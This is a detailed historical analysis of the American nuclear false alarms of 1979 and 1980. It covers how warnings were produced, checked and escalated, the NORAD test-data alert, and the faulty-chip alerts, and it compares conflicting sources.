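# The nuclear false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983: how operators overruled the machines, and how typical that was

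## How missile warnings were made, checked and acted on

An early warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that a country uses to detect a missile attack while the missiles are still in flight. The United States and the Soviet Union each built one during the Cold War, and both produced false alarms, which are reports of an attack when none is under way. The three best known happened in 1979, 1980 and 1983. On 9 November 1979, simulated data made American warning screens show a mass Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty chip in the American system generated reports of missiles that did not exist. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported launches from the United States. Each time, people decided that the report was false, and neither country launched missiles.

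Whether the operators prevented a nuclear war, as is usually said, depends on whether believing the machines would have led to a launch. That in turn depends on how a warning was produced, who could check it, and what it allowed each person who received it to do. Another question is whether such rescues were typical, or whether people remember these three because they ended well.

### From sensor to screen

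Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the June 1980 alerts for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their public report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes the order in which American sensors would have detected a real attack. Infrared satellites would first detect the heat of the rocket motors shortly after launch. Within minutes, the Pave Paws radars on the US coasts would pick up any missiles fired from submarines. Several minutes after that, the radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System would pick up intercontinental missiles fired from Soviet territory. Another radar, PARCS, would track those missiles only near the end of their flight.

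This order helped people judge whether a warning was real. In June 1978 a computer mistake in PARCS caused a seven-minute alarm. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, judged an attack very unlikely from the beginning, because PARCS was one of the last systems in the sequence and nearly all the others would have had to miss the attack (*Daily Report Item*, 1978). Odom's memos to Brzezinski are some of the best evidence of what these alarms were like at the White House. Satellite warnings could also be judged against a long record. *Items of Interest from the NMCC Visit* (Odom, 1978) notes that the satellites detected American, Soviet and other launches almost every day, so a launch on its own was no cause for alarm.

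The readings went to NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning command in Colorado, whose computers analysed them and sent the results to three other command posts. These were the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center (NMCC) in the Pentagon; and the NMCC's backup in Maryland.

The satellites and the Pave Paws radars sent sensor data directly to NORAD and the three other posts at the same time. For a submarine attack, a duty officer at SAC could therefore compare two separate computations, one straight from the sensors and one from NORAD. All the other radars reported to NORAD alone. From those, SAC and the Pentagon received only a display of the computer's summary, such as a count of incoming missiles, and officers there could not inspect the raw readings. Until the summer of 1980,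 NORAD's own staff had no screen showing what their computers were sending out.

NORAD's equipment also graded its alarms. The Department of Defense's *Questions Brought up at the Presidential Visit to the National Command Center* (1978), a set of answers for President Carter, defines three alarm levels. The highest was "almost certainly caused by a missile attack", and the department calculated that a false alarm at that level would occur less than once in 25 years. The same document lists two, 21 months apart, one caused by a personnel error in March 1975 and the other by a hardware fault in December 1976. Two events on two different sensor systems prove little about the calculation, but neither began with a sensor misreading a natural phenomenon. In both cases NORAD's commander, who added his own confidence rating, correctly gave a rating of "no".

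### The time available

A land-based missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning and the early warning radars about 15, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) by the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that collects declassified documents. Submarines could fire from much closer, and the older coastal radars gave only three to seven minutes' warning of submarine-launched missiles.

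Officers needed much of that time to assess the report, find the president and pass on any order, and the American missiles then had to get clear of their silos. A 1975 report from the RAND think tank, published by the National Security Archive (2019), allowed about seven minutes between a presidential decision and the Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based force, reaching high altitude. In October 1977 the deputy secretary of defense gave Carter working figures of 17 minutes for a land-based attack and a little over five for one from submarines. Robert Gates, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff, later put the president's own decision time at three to seven minutes. These figures are not quite consistent, probably because the people who gave them measured between different points, but they all leave little time to investigate a warning.

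The submarine figure mattered more than submarine missiles' share of the Soviet arsenal would suggest. Hart and Goldwater pointed out that these missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, so the whole system might work only for the first few minutes of an attack.

### Two kinds of sensor

The main safeguard against a sensor's mistake was dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor using different physics, normally satellites and radar, should both detect an attack before anyone treated it as real. Satellites detect heat and radars track solid objects, and few things in nature resemble a missile in both respects. The moon set off a false alarm on the early warning radars in October 1960, for example, but its infrared signal would not resemble a rocket motor's.

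Two warning systems that measure different things are very unlikely to give matching false alarms, provided their errors are independent. Analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas wrote that the chance of a false alarm from one system was negligible and the chance of matching false alarms from two such systems was "infinitesimal". The National Security Archive remarks that later analysts were less certain. Independence is plausible when the errors come from a stray reflection and a passing satellite. It fails when the fault is in a computer that handles the output of both sensors, because that one fault can put a consistent-looking attack on the screen when no sensor has detected anything. Operators can guard against such errors by going back to the direct sensor data, which is why it matters so much which posts received it.

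Confirmation also takes time. In an attack from the Soviet Union, the radars would detect the missiles several minutes after the satellites did, and there would still be time to use the radar data. If a submarine-launched missile were five minutes from impact, waiting for a second sensor could take up most of the remaining time.

### Three levels of call

When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the four command posts conferred by telephone. The lowest level of call was the Missile Display Conference, which the duty officers at the posts held several times a day on average. The commander of NORAD ended each one by judging whether the data showed a threat to North America.

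If he thought a threat was possible, the next step was a Threat Assessment Conference. This brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and it could direct the first steps to protect American forces. It also reached the White House switchboard, and through it Odom. The highest level was the Missile Attack Conference, which would bring in the president and all the senior officials. When Hart and Goldwater reported in October 1980, nobody had convened one in earnest.

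The National Security Archive (2024) has reconstructed a drill from 6 October 1977, in which Carter became the first president to take part in such a simulation. His deputy national security adviser recalled that more than 20 people were on the line and that Carter asked how he could take advice from people he did not know. Even at this level, the procedure meant that the most senior official on the call still had to decide whether the situation required the president.

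Odom was on a real Threat Assessment Conference at four in the morning on 3 October 1979. One of three West Coast radars had indicated, with high confidence, a submarine missile that would come down 150 nautical miles off Oregon. As Odom told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), it was "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system and to wonder what to do with the four or five minutes remaining. Strictly, the duty officer at the NMCC should have started a further emergency call to add Brzezinski, the defense secretary and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He considered it but held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The object was a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Odom took some comfort in knowing that the president could have been put on the line at once, but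 he thought the evidence was too uncertain for the president to make a confident decision.

Such a call could also follow a correct reading. In March 1980 Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands for training, and the sensors reported them accurately. Someone still had to decide what the reading meant, because the projected track of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom recorded in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980).

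### What a warning could set in motion

No American warning computer could fire a missile. Hart and Goldwater stress that only people could direct any action in response to a warning, so it is misleading to ask what would have happened if "the system" had simply acted on every warning. Literal execution, meaning following the standing instructions for a warning without asking whether the warning is true, required something different at each post.

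Until procedures changed after the June 1980 alerts, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of a missile attack. The crews then went to their aircraft and started the engines, which did not need a senior conference first. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written on the day of the second June alert, records that SAC crews started their engines although the alarm never reached the level of a Threat Assessment Conference. At that level, commanders could also launch the airborne command posts, aircraft from which they could direct a war if the ground centres were destroyed. A warning would have forced the president to decide quickly, but no instruction told him what to decide, and he could choose to wait.

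Starting engines is a reversible step that protects forces from a possible attack. Hart and Goldwater defended it as prudent and stressed that senior leaders controlled the many further steps required before a nuclear mission. Even after takeoff, a bomber could turn back, but a missile could not. American planners had recognized the importance of this difference by about 1960, when a National Security Council study expressed doubt that the country should ever launch "irrecallable" missiles on a warning system's evidence alone.

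Even reversible steps could be risky. After the June alerts, reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might detect American forces going on alert and respond in kind, with each side's alert prompting the other to go further. One official would give no assurance, and said only, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

In each of the three rescues, a person treated a machine's warning as false. This is poor evidence that people would refuse a launch order they believed to be well founded, since an officer who doubts one warning may be entirely willing to fight if he believes the next. The American system also had different people judge warnings and carry out launch orders. Hart and Goldwater wanted to keep that division, with one command judging whether the country was under attack and another responding. Nobody further down the chain was in a position to correct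 a wrong judgement at the top. A Minuteman crew had to check that a launch order was genuine, but checking the attack itself was not part of its job. Bruce Blair, who served on such a crew from 1972 to 1974 and later became a leading critic of rapid launch, recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times.

### Launch under attack

The importance of that judgement depended on the president's options, and he gained a new one on 1 October 1979. A version of the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the American plan for nuclear war, took effect that day with an option to "launch under attack". The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined this as carrying out the plan after warning of a nuclear attack and before the first impact. They gave the same definition for "launch on warning", the firing of missiles on sensor evidence alone. Blair reads "launch under attack" a little more narrowly, to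 mean that commanders had to wait for confirmation that an attack was real, though not for evidence of massive destruction. At first the option covered only the Minuteman force.

The case for launch on warning rested on deterrence. The Department of Defense expected its land-based missiles to become vulnerable in the early 1980s and to remain so for years. If Soviet planners had to assume that the silos might be empty when their warheads arrived, they would have little to gain from striking them. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, had found this argument persuasive since the early 1970s, though he conceded that launch on warning was not a "sure tactic". But at a meeting in January 1978, he seemed to Odom extremely reluctant to announce such a policy or even to let people think one existed. A Pentagon study that June accepted that the option might strengthen deterrence but rejected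 it as a way of preserving the missile force. A president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, the study said, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

Odom went further on 8 October, five days after the Oregon call, and urged Brzezinski to have Brown withdraw the option. In *Launch From Under Attack*, Odom (1979) wrote that the warning system was "just not good enough to let us know that our ICBMs are ..." (ICBMs are land-based intercontinental missiles). He was even more troubled by the high probability that an attacker would disable the warning system first. He also objected to the plan itself. It aimed at Soviet silos that would already be empty and at some conventional military targets, which would achieve little beyond provoking a major response. The explosions could also destroy American warheads arriving in a larger second strike. If the plan became known,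 it would undercut the official policy of controlling escalation.

The National Security Archive observes, fairly, that within weeks the satellites and radars would prove useful by showing that the November 1979 report was mistaken. That weakens Odom's blunt wording more than his worry. Sensors can quickly discredit a false report by detecting nothing, but to justify a launch they would have to confirm a true one, perhaps while under attack themselves, and leave time for a decision. A Pentagon report of mid-1981 doubted that this was possible. In one of its scenarios, with American forces already on high alert, the attacks on the command system came 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile broke the surface, and no combination of equipment and procedure was fast enough to assess the warning, decide and send the order in that time.

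Odom's memo probably never went further than Brzezinski. The option stayed in the war plan and was available to the president on 9 November 1979.

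## The NORAD test-data alert of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, warning screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed the Soviet Union launching an all-out missile attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400, and more than 200 of them appeared to come from submarines. A simulation for testing NORAD's new computers had got into the displays that officers used for real warnings. The system then automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as it would a real warning.

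The fullest account from the time is Harold Brown's explanation to Carter, which Odom sent to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) on 21 November. Brown was responsible for the system and had reason to present it well. But he was writing in secret to a president who could question him, and much of what he wrote can be checked against other records.

### The first eight minutes

When the attack appeared, NORAD's staff could not tell at once that it was false. They began the alerting and checking procedures for a mass raid, and at about the same time the deputy director for operations at the NMCC called a Threat Assessment Conference.

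Within 60 seconds of the first alarm, officers at SAC and the NMCC had noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. Brown attributed this to the direct paths from the sensors to these posts. NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute. The infrared satellites were working normally and showed none of the launches on the display. The radars were also working and had detected no submarine-launched missiles.

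Less than six minutes after the first alarm, the conference judged the threat to be false. Nobody thought it necessary to convene a Missile Attack Conference, which would have brought in the president.

The conference reached its formal judgement in six minutes, which is quick for several command posts but longer than the five minutes or so that Carter's working figures allowed for a submarine attack. If the 200 submarine missiles had been real, the first might have landed before then. The doubt that set in during the first minute prevented a hasty reaction.

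Two later accounts disagree about what NORAD concluded after eight minutes. According to the headline of a 2020 National Security Archive collection, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway". The Air Force Historical Foundation says NORAD was confident that "no strategic attack was underway". It adds that the test data went out for three minutes, but cites no source.

The foundation's version is almost certainly right. By Brown's account, the conference had dismissed the threat two minutes earlier, and nobody called the higher conference that a confirmed attack would have led to. When Senator Hart visited NORAD soon afterwards, officers told him that almost from the outset they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false, according to NORAD's record of the briefing, as reported by the National Security Archive. The two accounts share so much wording that they probably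 come from a single NORAD document, and the headline probably dropped the word "no", though only that document could confirm this. The gap between Brown's six minutes and the foundation's eight matters less, since the conference may have reached its judgement before NORAD formally stated its own.

### What the alarm set in motion

Ten fighters still took off almost immediately after NORAD alerted its interceptor force. The president's airborne command post left Andrews Air Force Base near Washington without him or the defense secretary on board.

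Brown reported both launches to Carter as problems to correct, and promised clearer procedures for them. The interceptors carried no nuclear weapons and turned back within minutes, according to the State Department's *TNF* (1979), a cable that briefed the NATO allies. The cable also said that the interceptors had taken off because of an earlier alert, but Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these incidents, found that there had been none.

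It is harder to establish whether the nuclear forces reacted. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered increased alert measures for any American nuclear force, but several later writers disagree. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says that missile crews were on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, says that the bomber and missile forces were on "full alert". Smith goes much further in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an undated article on a military website, writing that commanders notified the president and that Soviet forces responded in kind, "nearly starting a real World War III".

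Smith's version can be set aside because Carter complained in writing that nobody had told him. What Wright and Kimball say is more plausible than it may look, because SAC's standing instructions at that time, followed literally, would have sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft within the first minute or so. If Brown was right, SAC's duty officer either held back or saw the anomalies before acting. Perhaps some crews received a preliminary warning that Brown did not count as an increased alert measure. The cable to the allies matches Brown's account that no strategic unit moved towards a higher alert, but Pentagon officials had cleared it, so it hardly counts as independent evidence.

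Even so, Brown's account is more likely. When SAC crews did start their engines in June 1980, a White House memo recorded it the same day, and Brown defended the practice to Carter as a sensible precaution. He would have gained little by hiding engine starts in November 1979, in a top secret memo where he acknowledged the fighters and the command aircraft.

### The "wrong tape"

The usual account is that someone at NORAD loaded the wrong tape. Newspapers printed this within days, based on Pentagon briefings, but later accounts differ in the details. UPI (2019) reports that an officer put a war-games tape into the wrong machine, Wright writes that a technician inserted a training tape, and *Defensive Watch*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1985, describes a disk instead of a tape.

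There was a recorded scenario, but the National Security Archive calls the story a distortion. Software simulating an attack was being used to test NORAD's new computer system, the 427M, and part of the simulation "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". An Operations Review Board, which worked much like an aircraft accident inquiry, spent four months investigating how this happened and ran its last test on 14 February 1980. General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, then reported to the Air Force chief of staff that the board could not replicate the "precise mode of failure" of a device called the Message Generator Recorder. In his letter, which the National Security Archive has published, he left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

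The decision to test software on the system used to watch for missiles was more important than the individual slip suggested by the tape story. NORAD officials told Hart that they had recommended a separate computer for testing before the alert, and that the request had failed for "lack of funds".

*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO), describes the system under test as a network of 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions that was running five years late. Despite NORAD's objections about part of the system, the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had made it use a standard type of military computer that was poorly suited to processing warnings as they arrived. GAO blamed the recent warning failures on faulty procedures and weak software checks, and found no link between these failures and the way the government had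 bought the computers.

### The 3 a.m. call

The best-known story about the alert comes from Robert Gates's 1996 memoir, which retells it as Brzezinski told it to him. Odom woke Brzezinski with a phone call at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski told him to make sure that SAC was launching its planes, and waited for confirmation before calling the president. Odom called back to say that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. One minute before he planned to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

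In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979. Kimball's essay first gave the same date, and that version still appears in Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). In March 2020 Kimball changed the date to 3 June 1980, citing newly declassified documents, but still attributed the call to the simulated attack, although a faulty chip caused the June alert.

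The November records fit badly with the story that Brzezinski followed the alert by telephone from his bed at 3 a.m. A press report reproduced as NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) places the alert in the "morning", which would be an odd but possible description of 3 a.m. In the same report, defense officials say the alert was not urgent enough to notify top officials. They could have been hiding a call to the White House from reporters, as the National Security Archive suspects, but the secret papers are harder to explain that way. Brown did not mention any call to Brzezinski. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, wrote to him that Brown's memo was "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball" from which it was impossible to work out what had happened. Aaron's note, published in the State Department's *National Security Policy*, a volume of declassified records, would be strange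 if Brzezinski had followed the alert himself.

The hour fits June 1980 much better. Hart and Goldwater date the first false indications to about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June. The number of missiles on SAC's display rose within seconds, and SAC crews did prepare their aircraft. The faulty chip was replacing zeros with 2s, which could turn a count of zero into 2,200 but not into 250.

Odom's own notes make even this date doubtful. He wrote of the June conference, "I monitored the call last night – eerie". If he addressed that note to Brzezinski, as he did most of his notes on these alarms, he was reporting the call as news, which makes little sense if he had woken Brzezinski three times that night. There was a precedent for Odom listening alone, since he had told Brzezinski about the Oregon alarm of October 1979 only afterwards, in a memo.

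The hour in Gates's story probably comes from June 1980 and the simulated attack from November 1979. Brzezinski or Gates may have combined two or three alarms that occurred within eight months. Brzezinski may have had a frightening call on one of those nights, but no document confirms the sequence that Gates describes. The story is weak evidence that the United States came within a minute of asking Carter for a decision on 9 November.

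### Brezhnev's protest

On 13 November (the 14th in some other records), the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered an oral message for Carter from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. The secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, sent Carter the text that evening (Vance 1979). Brezhnev said that a false signal of nuclear attack was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and that such errors had to be excluded completely, "not 99, but all 100 per cent". He said the failure to report the incident to the president, the defense secretary or any other responsible official made it worse, because the world could be on the brink without the American leadership knowing.

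Brezhnev's message referred only to "reports", and its details match what American newspapers had printed. It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had detected the alert itself, so the message does not support Smith's claim that Soviet forces reacted.

Carter's advisers disagreed about whether Brezhnev's protest was sincere. NATO was due to decide in December whether to deploy new American missiles in Europe, and Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called the message "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign" and wanted a sharp answer. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, saw no reason to send another protest, and Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" in the margin of Odom's memo. In a memo of 16 November, published by the National Security Archive, Shulman asked whether Americans would not be worried to learn that a similar Soviet alarm had scrambled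 a dozen planes. He added that such false alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about handling them disturbed him. He drafted a plain reply that called Brezhnev's concern understandable.

The harder line won, partly because Vance accidentally approved a version that Shulman and others thought insulting. On 4 December a relatively junior State Department official gave it to the Soviet embassy. In the reply, the United States called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that its strategic forces were under reliable control. The Soviet government answered later that month that it had not meant to start a polemic and had acted out of "profound and natural concern".

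Carter agreed with Brezhnev on one of the disputed points. He wrote on his copy of Brown's explanation, "This was a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately." Brezhnev was right that the president had not known, but he had gone too far in saying that no responsible official knew, since the alert had reached a Threat Assessment Conference. Hart asked NORAD why nobody had told the president or the defense secretary. The briefers answered that they had thought the warning false almost from the start. That is a fair reason not to wake a president for a decision, but it does not explain why nobody told him promptly once the alert was over.

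### Brown's verdict on the system

Brown told Carter that the events of 9 November were reassuring overall. He said that the redundant warning paths had given people the basis for correct decisions, and that the design "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". The evidence supports him about the six minutes of the alert itself. Officers saw a convincing picture of an all-out attack but doubted it within a minute, and the organization did not overrule them.

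However, the officers did not need unusual nerve or intuition to doubt the display, because they could check it against direct data from the satellites and radars, which flatly contradicted it. Those data were still sound because the fault was in the computers that processed the sensors' output. The warning would have been much harder to dismiss if the direct links to the sensors had been down, or if the radars had happened to be tracking unrelated launches, as Wright points out. Brown's phrase also credits human judgement with the recovery but omits its part in the mistake, since people had chosen to run the tests on a live warning system.

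Brown was also too confident about the remedy. He wrote that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated", because from then on nobody could connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating in advance and warning everyone concerned. Test data entered the system as real twice more within four months, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March 1980 a computer at a new Pave Paws radar, not yet in service, treated a simulated target as real. The next day an operator in Australia, following a mistaken instruction, put a switch in the wrong position and sent out test data as genuine.

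Neither error led to a military reaction. On 5 March NORAD convened a Missile Display Conference a minute after the test tape started, and on 6 March it did so within four minutes of the order to throw the switch. Everyone involved in the second test had received 72 hours' notice, special lights showed that a test was under way, and the users shared an open voice line. The new precautions achieved less than Brown had promised Carter, since test data still passed as real, but they were useful because the people who saw the data knew where it probably came from.

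The more lasting remedy was the separate computer that NORAD had originally asked for. Approval for such equipment normally took 12 to 18 months but this time took less than two. The off-site test facility in Colorado Springs cost $16 million and reproduced the functions of the 427M, so programmers could test and deliberately overload new software without touching the live system. It began operating on 29 September 1980. By then, a fault unrelated to testing had sent false attack warnings to SAC and the Pentagon.

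## The faulty-chip alerts of May and June 1980

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were open. The messages travelled on the circuits that would carry a real attack report, and until June 1980 they had the same format as one, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. As long as the zeros kept arriving, duty officers at SAC, the Pentagon and the backup centre in Maryland knew that the line worked and that NORAD had no attack to report.

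### How zeros became missiles

A device called a communications multiplexer assembled these messages and sent them to the other posts, whose screens automatically displayed whatever arrived. It formatted the results of the sensor-data analysis for transmission but played no part in the analysis itself. According to Hart and Goldwater, an integrated circuit in this device began to fail and replaced some of the zeros with 2s. It did so at random, so the 2s could appear in the count of submarine missiles or of land-based ones, and at one post but not another. A count of 000 might reach SAC as 002 or 200 while the Pentagon still saw zeros.

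NORAD's own screen received its figures from the computers by another route. It showed no false missiles, as Harold Brown explained to Carter on 7 June in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The staff with the fullest view of the sensors therefore could not see the false attack and depended on the other posts to tell them of it.

The failed chip cost 46 cents, which made headlines. Chips fail often, but this failure could produce a false attack warning only because the routine message was an attack report with the numbers left at zero. The National Security Archive notes that the Pentagon acknowledged this by blaming "faulty message design" as well as the chip.

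### Six seconds on 28 May

The fault first appeared on 28 May. SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the backup centre in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. The screens at NORAD and the Pentagon showed nothing unusual. Officers immediately recognized the figures as an anomaly and took no action, though NORAD opened a technical investigation. The public did not learn of this episode until the government declassified papers decades later.

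Dismissing such an alert was not unusual. NORAD officials told Hart and Goldwater that a computer or a piece of communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of these failures before June 1980, which made it hard to tell an isolated error from the start of a series.

### Thirty-three minutes on 3 June

The next alert lasted much longer. This account combines the senators' report, Brown's memo and Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a talking paper by a captain on NORAD's staff. Budura's clock times run three hours ahead of the senators' for 3 June and more than four hours ahead for 6 June, so a single time-zone difference can't explain both gaps. The intervals between events match much better, so the table counts minutes from the first false display at SAC, at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington.

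| Minute | Event on 3 June | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine missiles, and 200 shortly afterwards | Department of Defense |
| 2 | SAC sounds the klaxon, and crews go to their aircraft and start the engines | Budura |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles | Department of Defense |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles | Department of Defense |
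| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a Missile Display Conference | Budura |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false | Budura |
| 24 | The duty officer raises the call to a Threat Assessment Conference | Budura |
| 26 | Pacific Command launches its airborne command post | Budura |
| 29 | NORAD formally answers "no" | Budura |
| 32 | The Threat Assessment Conference ends | Department of Defense |
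| 33 | SAC ends its alert | Department of Defense |

Only Hart and Goldwater mention that SAC's staff telephoned NORAD about the first display and were told that NORAD had no sign of a launch. They also report that SAC's display soon cleared and that the crews then shut down their engines but stayed in their aircraft. Brown's memo to Carter mentions the engines starting but not the shutdown, so it could give the impression that the bombers sat with engines running for half an hour. A Defense Department fact sheet of 4 June, published by the National Security Archive, confirms the shutdown and attributes the order to SAC's commander in chief.

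According to the same fact sheet, the president's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off at Andrews Air Force Base. The senior watch officer then told it to hold, because the submarine missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens. Neither Brown nor the senators mentioned this. If Brown was right that the Pentagon saw no missiles until the twelfth minute, the aircraft must have received the order to hold after that.

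The State Department received the most misleading figure for the length of the alerts. Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, told the secretary of state that the alarms of 3 and 6 June had each lasted about three minutes. He may have mistaken the time the officers took to recognize the error for the length of the alert. He also assured the secretary that the computer was only a "burglar alarm" and had no direct role in a decision to retaliate.

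### Why the officers disbelieved the screens

Air Force personnel gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for concluding, within minutes, that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected no missiles, the figures on the display did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and the information displayed at the different posts varied significantly.

The most important evidence was that the sensors had detected no missiles. Brown said the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's figures, so officers could compare the two without looking elsewhere. He thought this was why duty officers had known "from the beginning" that they were probably dealing with a false alarm. Radar data on land-based missiles went only to NORAD, but SAC could still check the satellites for the 2,020 the computer reported.

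The figures also helped officers doubt the warnings. The count rose from two missiles to 200 within seconds, and then 2,020 missiles of a different kind appeared. Shortly after the first conference began, a display showed that 220 land-based missiles had already landed. Officers who were still at their desks and talking to the other posts would have found this hard to believe.

The officers were partly lucky that the chip failed so erratically. If it had steadily shown the same plausible number on every screen, they could have checked that number only against the sensors. Disagreement between posts was also weaker evidence of a false alarm than it may seem. Bowsher (1985), the head of the GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that NORAD and the other command centres processed data differently and could reach different assessments from the same input. The Air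 Force had recognized the problem in 1980, but about half the differences remained five years later. Officers at two posts might therefore have seen somewhat different pictures of a real attack, but a gap as large as zero missiles at one and 2,020 at the other would have been very unlikely.

Scott Sagan has argued that the false alerts could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, the National Security Archive reports. For example, if the chip had failed during the Soviet submarine launches of March 1980, the sensor data would have matched a small part of what the computer showed, and the officers would have had to explain why.

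### From disbelief to the end of the alert

Brown (1980) wrote in *False Missile Alerts*, a second memo to Carter, that the appropriate people in the command posts had recognized the false data within two or three minutes. The alert lasted another half hour. The Pentagon's duty officer called the first conference about eleven minutes after they recognized the error, presumably because his own screen had just begun to show missiles. A minute later, NORAD judged the information false. That should have ended the alert, but nine minutes later the duty officer raised the call to a Threat Assessment Conference.

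Hart and Goldwater explain that he did this "as a way of terminating the incident" and to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. According to Brown, NORAD's assessment was requested at this point. Neither explanation is very satisfactory, since NORAD had already given its view and a Missile Display Conference could end an alarm. Perhaps the duty officer wanted more senior people to put a formal answer on record before he ended the alert. Ending a true alarm too soon would have been a far worse mistake than letting a false one run on for ten minutes.

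But a Threat Assessment Conference was a poor way to calm things down, because it triggered protective steps of its own. Pacific Command began to launch its airborne command post, Blue Eagle, simply because a conference was under way. Hart and Goldwater write that the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Budura puts the launch three minutes before NORAD's formal "no". The two accounts may differ only because one counts from the order and the other from take-off, since the aircraft needed seven minutes to get into the air. By either account, NORAD had assessed the warning as false well before the launch. Blue Eagle stayed up for several hours.

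Blue Eagle's flight is a clear case of instructions being followed literally. The aircraft's instructions depended on the level of the call, and nobody stopped them from taking effect, even though the command posts had rejected the warning. At Andrews an officer intervened, and the president's aircraft stayed on the ground.

### The fault returns on 6 June

Carter asked whether the two computer systems were connected and what had put the missiles on the display. Brzezinski (1980) replied in *Missile Warning Incident* that the systems were connected, though the connection had apparently not made both malfunction, and that the Defense Department could not yet answer the second question. Unlike in November, the president had learned of the alert soon enough to ask. The famous 3 a.m. call to Brzezinski may have happened that night, or it may not have happened at all.

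NORAD's staff put the computers back into the configuration of 3 June, hoping that the error would recur and reveal its source. They also installed software that was supposed to catch false data before it went out. The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and the software failed to stop it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles. A few seconds later, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the backup centre's showed 2,020.

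The conference procedure worked much faster this time. The Pentagon convened a Missile Display Conference after two minutes, NORAD gave its formal "no" about 90 seconds later, and the conference closed after four minutes in all. The permanent telephone link set up between the posts after the first alert probably helped, and it must also have helped that everyone had seen the same thing three days before. The GAO is almost certainly wrong to list 6 June among the Threat Assessment Conferences. Hart and Goldwater do not count it as one, and the White House memo from that afternoon puts the alert below that level.

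Three days' experience had made the officers on the conference call quicker to reject the warning, but SAC again sounded its klaxon after two minutes, and its crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, as they had on 3 June. The crews soon shut the engines down, but SAC kept its alert going until the seventeenth minute, thirteen minutes after the conference had closed. By Budura's chronology, false figures kept appearing until the fourteenth minute, so SAC's officers seem to have waited for the screens to settle.

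NORAD could probably have avoided the second alert. As in November 1979, its staff were investigating a problem on equipment that other posts relied on for real warnings, and the separate test facility would not open until September. NORAD also had a standby computer with completely different hardware and software. It switched to this computer after 6 June, though it lost some displays for assessing an attack in detail. If it had switched on 3 June, engineers might have been able to look for the fault without sending SAC another false warning. In his memo to Carter the day after the second alert, Brown described the failed software but did not mention that NORAD had been trying to reproduce the error.

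The faulty-chip explanation is good but not quite complete. All three alerts occurred with the same computer configuration, and engineers at Ford Aerospace identified the chip as the cause after they and several laboratories had ruled out tarnish on its pins. But a chip that only turned zeros into 2s could not have produced the 9,000 missiles of 28 May or the 6 that the Pentagon saw on 6 June. In binary, 2 differs from 0 in one digit, an error one failing component might make, whereas 6 and 9 each differ from 0 in two. In July Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again under test, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

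### SAC's instruction and the new rule

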